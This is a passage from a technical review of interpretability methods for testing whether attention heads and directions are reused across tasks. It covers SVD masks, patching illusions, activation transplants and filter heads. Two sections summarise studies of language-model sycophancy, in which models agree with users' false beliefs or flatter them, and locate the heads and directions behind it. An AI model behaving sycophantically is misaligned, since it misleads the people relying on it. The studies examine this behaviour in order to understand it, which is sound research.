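3. Run the model on a task. In the OV and MLP matrices, a term with a mask of 1 uses the original prompt, and a term with a mask of 0 uses the contrast prompt. In the QK matrices, a mask of 0 simply removes the term.
4. Adjust the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while keeping as few terms as possible.

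For an OV circuit, the masked output is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\left[m_k\,(v_k\cdot\bar x)+(1-m_k)\,(v_k\cdot\bar x_c)\right]u_k$$

where $\bar x_c$ comes from the contrast prompt. The QK matrices need the different rule because all their terms feed one softmax, and mixing terms from two prompts could produce misleading attention scores.

The table shows how well the masked models reproduced the original. In the gender task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun.

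| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from the full model | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70%, 79% |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75%, 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |

The kept directions preserve most of the behaviour on the first two tasks. Exact match on greater-than is low, but this may overstate the failure, because many later years are correct and a small change in the scores can change which one ranks first. The KL divergence on greater-than is close to that on IOI. Keeping only these directions still loses nine points of accuracy on IOI, so they don't fully explain the behaviour on that task.

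Two random sets of six directions, drawn from a head's 64, would share about 0.6 of a direction on average (6 × 6 / 64), so an overlap of three or four between two tasks would be well above chance. But two features of the method complicate the comparison.

The first is that singular vectors are not always unique. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$, then

$$u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top=\frac{(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top+(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top}{2}$$

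so either pair of directions describes the matrix equally well. A single operation might also lie along a combination of several singular directions, in which case the masks would spread it over all of them. Ahmad and colleagues concede that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match meaningful operations.

The masks also depend on the contrast prompts. In the gender task, one direction in head 11.7 raises the scores of feminine words and has a very large singular value (22.07). Its mask is almost zero because the head uses it about equally for men and women (0.755 and 0.774 on average). The direction may well matter to the model's output, but it does not help the model choose between "he" and "she". Two tasks with different kinds of contrast could therefore yield different masks even when the head does the same thing in both.

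### Three directions in head 9.6

Head 9.6 is one of the mover heads in the IOI circuit. Ahmad and colleagues describe three of its QK directions, which affect where the head attends:

| Direction | Mask | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | the first token in the text |
| 7 | 0.64 | names (average score +3.52) over actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44) |
| 28 | 0.97 | names, usually more at their first mention than at their second |

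For direction 28, the score for "Kevin" falls from 5.22 at the first mention to 2.07 at the second. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a head can follow one rule using several directions. The head adds up all its QK terms before the softmax, so the three directions contribute to a single choice of where to attend. For example, "prefer names to verbs" and "prefer a name's first mention" are both useful parts of the rule "attend to the name that has not been repeated". The several-operations reading would gain support if different tasks needed different directions.

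Ahmad and colleagues also report that directions 1 and 7 behave the same way across tasks. This is the right kind of comparison, but they illustrate it with attention scores on individual prompts and don't measure how often it holds. Even with such a measure, direction 1 would be weak evidence of reuse, because they found directions favouring the first token in several other heads, including 5.5, 9.1, 9.9 and 10.0. This looks like the generic-component reading, applied to a direction rather than a whole head. Direction 28 is more specific to names, so finding it active in a second task would be stronger evidence of reuse.

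Head 6.9 is better suited to this comparison because it is an induction head in the IOI circuit and also matters for greater-than. In greater-than, direction 2 of the head has a mask of 1.00 and gives its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year on every prompt. Direction 7 picks out the same digits on 83.3% of prompts, but its mask is almost zero, so removing it would have little effect on the task. Attention scores alone would have suggested that the model relied on both directions. Comparing the head's masks in the two tasks would directly test whether both use the same part of it.

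The gender task provides some causal evidence that individual directions influence the choice of pronoun. Ahmad and colleagues took the directions that respond to gender, in several heads, and replaced each one's strength with its average on prompts of the other gender. This turned 83.5% of the "he" predictions into "she" on masculine prompts, but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions into "he" on feminine prompts. To flip every prediction, they had to double the effect for masculine prompts and multiply it by five for feminine ones. At their natural strength, then, the directions don't completely control the choice.

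### Channels between heads

The directions a head writes matter only if something later reads them. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used SVD to study this connection. They found that the model writes certain features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read, and that known interactions between heads in different layers can be predicted from the weights alone.

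If one term of an inhibition head's OV circuit writes along $u$, it contributes $W_Q u$ to a mover head's query. When this contribution is large, $u$ is a possible channel between the two heads. The researcher can find such directions without running the model on any prompt, but still has to check that the model uses the channel, since a connection in the weights may carry no signal on a given task.

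Merullo and colleagues found low-rank channels in IOI and then studied a task in which the model must recall an item from a list. The model has trouble copying the right item when many items must fit in the limited space. Using a channel found in one task to predict errors in another is a more demanding test of reuse than looking for the same heads in both.

Comparing channels could also show reuse that an overlap count misses. The inhibition heads in IOI and the content gatherers in Colored Objects have no heads in common, but both groups may write into the same directions of the movers' queries. If they do, the movers receive the same kind of signal in both tasks, only from different heads. If they don't, the case for a shared algorithm is weaker than the 78% overlap suggests.

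### Sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* includes the most extensive directional test. One task measures sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The user offers an answer to a trivia question, which may be right or wrong, and asks whether it is correct. The second task, which the researchers call factual lying, asks whether a statement is true or false and uses different trivia questions. (The model need not lie in it. The name refers to the difference between its activations on true and false statements.)

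In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads on one task were also top heads on the other. To see whether these heads write similar things in both, the researchers used the following comparison:

1. For each task, average a head's output at the last token over one kind of prompt, such as those with a wrong answer, and subtract its average over the other kind.
2. Compute the cosine between the resulting difference vectors for the two tasks.
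3. Shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong", recompute the cosine, and repeat this many times to find out how large it can be when the labels mean nothing.

The subtraction removes whatever the head writes both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The table shows the cosines for the 20 most important heads in six models.

| Model | Mean cosine | Heads above 0.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
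| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 20 of 20 | 0.59 to 0.90 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | 15 of 20 | −0.13 to 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 13 of 20 | −0.07 to 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.52 | 10 of 20 | −0.03 to 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 7 of 20 | −0.18 to 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 8 of 20 | −0.27 to 0.80 |

The result is strong for Gemma-2-2B and mixed for the other models. In five of the six models, at least one important head has a negative cosine, so the researchers make their claim about the set of heads as a whole.

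The lower averages are hard to judge without the third step. The researchers give numerical baselines only for the residual stream as a whole, where the 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines ranges from 0.30 to 0.50. This is surprisingly high, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The baselines are probably high because a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, so even meaningless differences tend to line up. The real residual-stream cosine for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.437, against a baseline of 0.38. If the baselines for single heads are about as high, a mean of 0.43 is weak evidence of a shared direction, but 0.81 is still good evidence.

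The test does identify one clear case where an overlap count would have been misleading. In Gemma-3-27B, eight of the top 15 heads were the same in both tasks, about 70 times the number expected by chance, but the mean cosine of the top 20 was 0.06. The researchers attribute this to heads in the first layer, whose outputs are about 100 times larger than those in other layers. These heads rank highly on any task because the ranking depends on the size of the change in a head's output.

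### Do the shared heads detect the error?

The researchers also tested agreement with opinions that have no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly for sycophancy, factual lying and opinions. The direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. The researchers conclude that opinions reuse the same heads but not the full circuit.

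This may be right, but perpendicular outputs don't establish it. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to much the same tokens, mainly punctuation and parts of the prompt template, whether the user is right or wrong. The researchers infer that the information about correctness is already present in what the heads read. The heads may therefore be passing on a result computed by earlier components. A head that copies whatever information is at those tokens would write one direction for a factual error and another for an opinion, just as a copying head writes different directions for "Matthew" and "blue".

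A control experiment in Gemma-2-2B suggests that the heads are at least somewhat specialised. When the comparison task was a different question-answering task that still required judging correctness, 13 of the top 15 heads were shared. When the comparison task did not involve correctness, only five were shared. Chance alone would predict one shared head, well below five, so some of the heads probably have a broader role.

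The two factual tasks also differ in how much they depend on the heads. Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The model seems to need these heads to resist a mistaken user, but not to recognise a false statement. Yet in path patching, the effects of 275 individual connections correlated at 0.993 between the tasks. Both results can hold if other components supply the information about a false statement when the shared heads are zeroed. Even so, a head that writes the same direction in two tasks may be essential to only one.

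### The name of the task

Some heads write words that describe the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* calls them lexical task heads. The paper identifies them by passing each head's output directly through the model's final layer, which turns a vector into scores for words, and taking the ten highest-scoring words. A head qualifies if, on at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of these words describes the task.

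In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 writes a vector that decodes to "cities" when the prompt asks for the capital of Japan. It does the same when the prompt gives only examples, such as England and London followed by Korea and Seoul. When the prompt asks which company makes a product, its output decodes to "companies". Head 13.22 produces "opposite" in an antonym task and "multiple" in a plurals task.

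These examples support the researchers' warning about reused heads, at least at the level of the vector. But "cities" and "companies" both name the kind of answer the prompt calls for, so the head may apply one general operation that maps a request to the category of its answer. Head 13.22 fits this description less well, because "opposite" describes a relation rather than a category. The broader description "name the task" would cover all four cases, but it is vague enough to cover nearly anything such a head could write.

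In a patching experiment, the researchers averaged the outputs of the lexical task heads on prompts that named or illustrated a task, such as giving a country's capital. They then inserted these averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". For the capital task, outputs from instructions and from examples both made the model more likely to give the capital. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

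This supports a shared signal across different ways of posing one task. It can't show whether the capital and currency tasks share an operation, because the experiment measured accuracy on capitals. If the head writes the requested category, it should write "currency" in the currency task, and inserting that output into the capital task should lead the model to answer "yen". The experiment would count that answer as a failure, even though a shared operation should produce it. Counting "yen" answers would be a better measure.

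A researcher could also test the mapping on tasks that weren't used to name the head, by writing down the expected category for each, such as "languages" or "animals", and then decoding the head's output. Matches on most of these tasks would support the mapping. Meeting the definition of a lexical task head isn't enough evidence by itself, because a head can qualify even if its output describes the task on only one prompt in ten.

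### When heads and directions disagree

Comparing heads and comparing directions can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found this with warm, flattering and conflict-avoiding styles of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model 948 social situations under a system prompt for each style and under a neutral prompt, then subtracted the neutral activations from those for each style. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions of these differences.

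They tested the directions by adding the top eight to a neutral run, and tested the heads by ablating them.

| Style | Share of the behavioural shift recovered by eight directions | Heads that matter selectively, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 | 26 |
| Flattering | 0.98 | 0 |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.40 | 0 |

Flattery looks highly localised when we compare directions, but not at all when we compare heads. Both results can hold because many heads with general roles can each contribute a little to the same direction. These directions describe the whole residual stream after a layer, so we can't tell from them which head wrote them.

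Whether the styles appear to share a mechanism also depends on the level of analysis. Jain and colleagues state in their abstract that the styles rely on distinct attention circuitry, but in their detailed results they report that the styles largely share a set of heads and that only the warm style has dedicated ones. In the residual stream, the strongest directions for the three styles are nearly parallel, and the styles differ in the weaker directions. Comparing only the strongest direction would therefore suggest one kind of sycophancy, while comparing all eight would suggest three related kinds.

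Removing the directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's activation, after correction for random directions. Ablating all the highest-priority heads for the warm style disrupted less than 5% of the layer's effect. The directions are therefore enough to induce a style but not necessary to maintain it, presumably because the model represents the style in other ways.

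Different system prompts could also be easy to separate because they contain different instructions. Jain and colleagues partly address this by using situations without personas, where a classifier still identified the style from layer 18 activations with 96.7% accuracy. But the situations are also worded differently between styles, and the study covers only one model.

### Units smaller than a head

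If a head can carry out several operations, and some operations are spread over several heads, it may be better to replace the head as the unit of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method that trains a substitute for a model's attention layer. The substitute has many more heads than the original, but each writes along only one direction and only a few are active at a time. Unrelated operations that shared an original head could then be separated, and an operation spread over several original heads could be captured by a single new one.

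The parameter-decomposition method from Bushnaq and colleagues instead divides the model's own weight matrices into pieces. These resemble the terms in an SVD, but they need not be perpendicular. The method also takes into account which directions the model uses together, which SVD can't do because it is computed from the weights alone.

A researcher could trace two tasks and count the units both use. This would avoid treating, for example, the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a single component. But Luger and colleagues object that units with a single output direction can split one operation into many.

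Consider a head that copies any of ten words with perpendicular vectors $w_1$ to $w_{10}$:

$$W_O W_V=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k w_k^\top$$

Copying ten words takes ten output directions, one for each word. A method that allows only one direction per unit might therefore assign each word its own unit. If the first five words are names and the other five are colours, the names task would use units 1 to 5 and the colours task would use units 6 to 10. The two tasks would share no units, even though the head follows the same rule in both.

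Smaller units are therefore better for detecting when different operations merely share a location than for showing that one operation is reused. Grouping units that attend under the same condition and relate their input to their output in the same way might fix this. In the example, all ten would belong together because each raises the score of the word it reads. The researcher would still have to decide which relations count as the same, the same problem that arose for heads.

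### When patching creates a route

Patching a single direction inside a head can give a false positive, because the patch can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use on that task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

For example, suppose a head has two output directions. In task A, the first direction encodes the answer as +1 for one candidate and −1 for the other, but later components read only the second direction, which is always zero. The head's output is $h=(1,0)$ on the original prompt and $h_c=(-1,0)$ on the contrast prompt.

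Replacing the whole output has no effect on the answer, because the second number remains zero. Now suppose that a researcher patches only along the mixed direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

$$h' = h+\big((h_c-h)\cdot v\big)\,v=(1,0)+(-1,-1)=(0,-1)$$

The patch changes the second number from 0 to −1, and later components respond. This may reverse the model's answer, so $v$ appears to carry the decision. In an ordinary run, however, the information is carried only by the first direction, which has no effect. The second direction carries no information, although changing it would affect the answer.

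In a head that two tasks share, this could be mistaken for reuse. The second direction may be inactive in task A because it belongs to an unrelated operation in task B. A search for the most effective direction might then return $v$ for task A and $(0,1)$ for task B. Their cosine of 0.71 would look like good evidence of a shared direction, even though the two tasks normally share nothing inside the head.

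Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that sound explanations can also meet this technical definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice partly reflect how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Their reply has some merit, because almost any direction in a real network can be split into a part that later components read and a part they ignore, so finding both parts does not prove that the direction is an artefact.

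Patching the head's whole output as well is a useful check. If changing one direction has a much larger effect than changing everything, as it does in the example, the patch has probably created a combination that the model would not produce by itself. Measuring how much each direction varies between ordinary prompts also helps. Ahmad and colleagues' masks are less prone to this problem than a free search, because they can only scale fixed singular directions, not rotate them into whatever mixture changes the answer most.

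## Intervening on shared heads and moving activations between tasks

Even if a head writes similar directions in two tasks, later components may use its output differently. To test this, researchers change what the head does in one task and check whether the rest of the model responds as it does in the other task.

### Repairing the colours circuit

Merullo and colleagues ran such a test on GPT2-Medium, which often picks one of the two wrong colours on Colored Objects. In IOI, three inhibition heads and one negative mover steer the model away from the wrong name. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads don't single out the wrong colours, and the negative mover typically gives the colour words less than 5% of its attention.

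The researchers therefore set the attention of these four heads by hand. At the last position of each prompt, they made each head split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover (19.1) | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Forcing all four heads caused no new errors. The separate gains add up to about 60 points, more than the 44 points gained by forcing them together, so either change alone would fix many of the prompts.

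The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, because this head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are more informative because in IOI they work mainly through the mover heads. If they affect the movers in the same way on the colour task, the movers should attend less to the wrong colours. On the 496 prompts that the model had originally answered correctly, the movers' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The main movers are in layers 15 to 19, so the negative mover in layer 19 acts too late to have changed their attention.

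Merullo and colleagues also compared each head's original effect on the final scores with how much its contribution changed after the intervention. The rank correlation was 0.69, which suggests that the change was concentrated in the movers. Inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to, but this effect is too small to explain the improvement.

### Can the model use the step, or does it?

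Merullo and colleagues conclude that GPT2-Medium has learned a modular subcircuit for inhibition and copying that it can use on very different inputs. The best argument for this is that the experiment could easily have failed. They worked out what the heads should do from an account of IOI in a smaller model. If the movers had used different query directions to choose between colours than to choose between names, the inhibition heads' output would have had little effect on them.

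But the experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Forcing a head's attention bypasses its QK circuit, so the experiment can't test whether the head attends under the same condition in both tasks. In ordinary runs it apparently doesn't, since the inhibition heads attend to a repeated name in IOI, while in Colored Objects they attend to colours that have not been repeated. Without the intervention, they slightly hurt performance in Colored Objects. The repair therefore shows that the downstream heads respond as they do in IOI, but not that the model normally uses the inhibition step in both tasks.

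The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Heads with almost no direct effect on the scores have little room to change, so the important heads would probably change most under any intervention that made the right answer clearer. Two controls would help. In the first, forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the correct colour should make the mover heads attend to it less and reduce accuracy. In the second, forcing random heads from the same layers to attend to the wrong colours should have very little effect.

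Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't activate the inhibition heads correctly by itself because the information about which object matters may arrive too late for them to use. The content gatherers, which bring forward the object in the question, are mostly in layers 11 and 12, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If this explanation is right, a deeper model might use its inhibition heads on Colored Objects without intervention, which would be much better evidence of reuse.

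### Predicting the answer before a transplant

Cross-task transplantation inserts an activation from one task into a run of another. It is a more demanding test because the experimenter does not specify what the head attends to. It is most useful when each explanation predicts a different answer.

Suppose the source prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists a guitar, a hammer, a plum, a truck and a lamp, and asks for the vehicle. The researcher moves an activation from the end of the first prompt to the end of the second.

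| What the activation contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The criterion "fruit" | plum |
| The position of the source answer (second) | hammer |
| The source answer itself | peach |
| Nothing that changes the choice | truck |
| General disruption | no consistent answer |

If the shared-operation reading is right, a head that supplies the criterion should make the model answer "plum". If the head performs unrelated operations in the two tasks, "truck" or an inconsistent answer is more likely. A head that responds only to a surface trigger in both prompts would produce much the same output in both, so the answer should again be "truck". An answer of "plum" would still be compatible with the generic-component reading, which needs a separate ablation test.

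The two prompts in this example are very similar. A transplant into "How many vehicles are in this list?" would be a stronger test, provided the list contains different numbers of fruits and vehicles. If the criterion transfers, the model should count the fruits.

### Moving a request into another story

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used transplants to study retrieval, in which a model has to find the answer to a request in a context. For instance, one prompt might tell a story set in Valencia and ask about the city, while another tells a story about Michael in Cusco and asks about the character's name. They copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

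In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result depends on the layer. With these two stories, the pattern would be as follows:

- Before layer 13, the transplant has no effect, and the model answers "Michael".
- At layers 15 and 16, the model answers "Cusco", which is the first prompt's request applied to the second prompt's story.
- After layer 27, the model answers "Valencia", because the transplant carries the finished answer.

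Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. At these layers, the model gave the predicted answer as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

They repeated the experiment on 18 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 tasks that included question answering, translation and coding. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was more than 70% accurate. In 98 of them, the answer predicted by request-patching received at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer.

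This range is impressive, but the figure is somewhat generous. Each combination counts only the layer where the effect was strongest. Prompts were also paired at random, and the question-answering tasks have only three kinds of question, so in about a third of the pairs both prompts probably asked for the same thing. On those pairs, the model would give the "predicted" answer even if the transplant did nothing. The accuracy result for Pythia-2.8b corrects for such chance successes, but the 70% threshold for probability does not.

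The result is also limited evidence about shared heads. The source and destination always came from the same task or from differently arranged versions of it. Nobody, for example, inserted a request from a question into a translation prompt. And because the transplant replaces the whole residual stream at that position, it doesn't show which heads or MLP blocks supplied the request.

Variengien and Winsor found much less regularity among individual components in Pythia-2.8b. For each question-answering prompt, they listed the heads and MLP blocks that contributed more than 3% of the direct effect on the answer. On average, prompts shared only 18% of these components. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt with different contrast prompts gave an overlap of 73–83%, so noise in the method explains only part of the difference. Some heads contributed strongly for just one city, such as Cusco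 or Valencia, and hardly at all for others.

Counting shared heads could suggest that prompts from a single task use different algorithms, even though the model handles them in the same two stages, first processing the request and then doing the retrieval. Transplanting activations can reveal these shared stages, but it doesn't show that the same heads carry them out.

### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) transplanted activations at the level of heads to study how Llama-70B selects items from a list. When the prompt asks for a fruit, certain heads in the middle layers attend from the last position to the fruit. The researchers call these filter heads and propose that their queries contain the criterion, while the keys describe the items.

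To test this, they moved only the query. In the earlier notation, the query at the last position is $W_Q x_i$. After the transplant, the head's score for item $j$ in the new list is proportional to

$$q_{\text{source}}\cdot k_j^{\text{destination}}$$

If the query contains the criterion "fruit", the head should attend to the fruit in the new list, even though the new prompt asks for a vehicle. The keys and values still come from the new prompt.

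The experiment had three main steps:

1. Using 1,024 pairs of prompts about types of object, learn which heads' queries to replace. The search raises the score of the target item, lowers the scores of the others, and penalises each additional head. It selected 79 heads, under 2% of the total.
2. Take 512 new pairs that the model answers correctly and replace the queries of all 79 heads at once.
3. Count a success if the item that meets the source criterion now scores higher than every other item in the destination list.

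The researchers then used the same heads with other kinds of criterion.

| Criterion | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyme | 4.1% |

The search used only objects, so the result for professions tests generality. As a description of the operation, "select an item by its meaning" fits the results better than the broader "select the item that meets the criterion," which wrongly predicts success on rhymes, where the intervention failed.

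The transplant also worked between languages and between different list formats. Its success rate stayed close to 80% with seven other items in the list. Replacing the queries of 79 random heads or 79 induction heads never produced the target answer.

### When heads transfer but their activations do not

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared six tasks that require the model to apply a criterion to a list: naming the matching item, giving its multiple-choice label, naming the first match, naming the last match, counting the matches, and saying whether any item matches.

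They tested whether heads found on one task also work on another, with both the source and destination prompts taken from the second task. Among the four selection tasks, the heads mostly worked, with success rates of at least 70% except for some transfers of heads found on multiple-choice prompts. Separately, they tested whether a query recorded in one task works when inserted into another. For the tasks about the first and last match, it mostly did not.

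The tasks use many of the same heads, and queries can carry a criterion within each task, but they don't transfer well between tasks. Counting the shared heads can't reveal this poor transfer. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the queries combine the criterion with other information about the task. The heads might still perform the same basic operation, but the result doesn't show that they do.

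Heads found on the selection tasks did not transfer to counting, though heads found on counting partly worked for selection. The researchers also tested how much each task depends on its own filter heads by preventing the last token from attending through them to anything except the start marker.

| Task | Heads | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the match | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
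| Give its label | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check for a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The selection tasks depend heavily on these heads, but counting and checking do not. Llama-70B seems to have another way of doing those two, even though all six tasks could be described as filtering a list. The 0.4% for multiple choice is well below what guessing among the labels would give, which suggests that the heads do more in that task than supply a criterion. Without them, the model may not produce a suitable label at all.

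### Heads found on one relation affect others

The filter heads seem to perform a useful operation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* instead studies a harmful one called contextual entrainment, in which a word becomes more likely just because it appeared earlier. In the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence is true, but it makes the model more likely to complete the second with "Tokyo".

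Niu and colleagues had earlier found heads whose removal reduces this effect and argued that these heads are largely specific to one task or relation. In the new study, researchers tested this claim in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 relations, such as country and capital, sport and equipment, or object and colour. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer, then removed the same heads on prompts about other relations.

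Let $M$ be the score of the right answer minus the score of the distracting one. The recovery is

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{heads removed}}-M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

A value of 0 means no improvement, and a value of 1 means that removing the heads restores the whole margin lost to the distractor. The researchers grouped the relations into four families, including part–whole relations and categories.

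| Where the search found the heads | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Same relation | 1.40 |
| Another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
| A relation in a different family | 0.84 |
| Nowhere (80 random heads) | −0.09 |

Most of the effect therefore transfers even to unrelated relations, though more of it transfers to similar ones. A search on all the relations together also found 80 heads, and 75 of these appeared in at least one of the single-relation searches. In Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, 79 of the 80 did.

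General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the result. On prompts from a separate dataset with no distracting sentence, the correct word was among the model's top three predictions 82.9% of the time before the shared heads were removed and 84.1% after. But on tests of learning from examples in the prompt, top-ten accuracy fell from 66.9% to 61.0% for arbitrary mappings, so the heads probably have some other uses.

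A recovery above 1 suggests that removing the heads does more than cancel the distractor. The researchers therefore tried a milder intervention, replacing the heads' final outputs on the distracted prompt with their outputs on the clean one. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin, compared with 6.5% for heads that the single-relation searches had rarely found.

These results make it unlikely that each relation uses a completely separate set of heads. They show that an ablation transfers between relations, but not that an activation does, because the replacement outputs always came from a clean version of the same question. Every distracted prompt also repeats a sentence template, so the shared heads could be responding to the repeated wording. Testing that requires prompts that vary the repetition while keeping the task the same.

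### When a transplant carries the answer

A transplant can look like reuse when it only carries over the source answer, as the "Valencia" result clearly shows for late layers. Researchers can guard against this by choosing prompts for which the source answer, the original destination answer and the predicted new answer all differ, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did.

Variengien and Winsor tested whether Pythia-12b was answering a question about a story or following a misleading passage placed before the question. When the passage named the wrong city, inserting the request from a trusted prompt changed the model's output in 85.5% of cases. When the passage named the correct city, the output changed in only 14% of cases. Both mechanisms then led to the same answer, so inserting the request usually couldn't show which one the model was using.

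Using source and target prompts with different answers doesn't rule out every false positive. A query that contains only "peach" might match "plum" better than "truck" because the two fruits have similar vectors. The head would appear to apply the criterion "fruit" without representing it separately from the source answer. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded queries from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed no fruits. The transplant still succeeded in 80% of cases, which is good evidence that the query contains the criterion.

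The query sometimes also carried the source answer's position, and in some failed transplants the model selected the item in the same position in the new list. The researchers reduced this error by moving the source answer to different positions and averaging the resulting queries, which raised success by 7–10 points. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and weakens the part that depends on position.

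They also checked that the model was comparing the query with the items. After inserting the "fruit" query, they swapped the filter heads' keys between the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases, as expected if the heads use keys to identify which item is a fruit.

A transplant can also give the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the misleading patches of single directions discussed earlier. Variengien and Winsor tested for this by comparing the transplant with a reference prompt that contained the second story and the first question. In the case they examined, the attention heads' direct effects were on average about 11% lower after the transplant than on the reference prompt, and the MLP blocks' effects were about 5% higher. The model therefore seems to have answered in much the usual way.

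### When a shared operation fails the test

A failed transplant doesn't prove that two tasks use different operations, because other heads often compensate. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that replacing the query of a single filter head often had too little effect to change the answer. The other filter heads still carried the original criterion, and backup heads could undo the change, so the researchers replaced the queries of many heads together. The search for these heads could have found an artificial combination that happens to produce the right answer, so testing them on new criteria, such as professions, is an important control.

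MLP blocks may compensate too. Variengien and Winsor forced every attention head in Pythia-2.8b to attend to a story as it would if the question asked for the character's name, although the prompt asked for the season. The model gave the name a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request-patching. They suspect that late MLP blocks still had access to the original question and worked against the change, but did not test this directly.

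The destination may also lack the information the operation needs. A query for "Chinese" can't select the right person if the model hasn't yet added nationalities to its representations of the names. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put an instruction to recall each person's nationality before the list, the success rate rose from 50.4% to 62.5%. A similar instruction raised the rate for landmarks from 57.6% to 67.0%. The transplants had therefore failed partly because the new list's representations lacked this information, even though the query contained a usable criterion.

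A model can also solve the same problem by a different method. When the question comes before the list, Llama-70B can check each item as it reads the list and mark the ones that match, so at the end it only has to find the mark. Replacing the items' representations with versions from neutral text, which removes any marks, reduced accuracy to 46.1% when the question came first but only to 96.1% when it came last. When the question came first, moving a mark to another item also made the model choose that item.

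Query transplants between two question-first prompts almost never worked, but queries taken from question-first prompts worked 39.8% of the time when inserted into question-last prompts. The criterion was therefore still partly present in the question-first queries, and much of the failure came from the prompts that received them. Inserting an activation into a prompt where similar transplants are known to work can reveal this kind of false negative.

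If two tasks encode the same criterion differently, a researcher could fit a linear map between them, such as from queries that ask for the first fruit or vehicle to queries that simply ask for a fruit or vehicle, then test it on animals and buildings. Success on the new categories would suggest a common operation with different encodings. Repeating the procedure with mismatched categories would show how well the map can do without a real correspondence.

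Transplanting activations directly between IOI and Colored Objects would face this problem. The inhibition signal carries information about a name, which is useless for choosing a colour, and about a position. The position information comes from prompts with two candidate names close together, while a Colored Objects prompt has three candidate colours and an earlier worked example. Even if the heads perform the same operation in both tasks, the position signal might not point to anything relevant unless the prompts have matching layouts.

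## Prompts that separate repeated words from the operation

Every IOI prompt repeats a name, and every Colored Objects prompt repeats an object. A head that responds to any repeated word would be active in both tasks, even if the tasks had nothing else in common. This could explain much of the overlap between the two circuits' early heads, but probably little of the overlap between their late heads.

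### How the contrast prompt selects the heads

Merullo and colleagues used contrast prompts that change the second "Robert" in IOI and the object named in the Colored Objects question. In both tasks, the changed word is a second mention, so each contrast also changes which word is repeated.

GPT-2 processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so its activations before the changed word are the same in both runs, and patching them has no effect. To turn the changed word into a different answer, the model has to connect it with its earlier mention, and patching will pick out the heads that make this connection. The method is therefore bound to favour heads that detect repetition.

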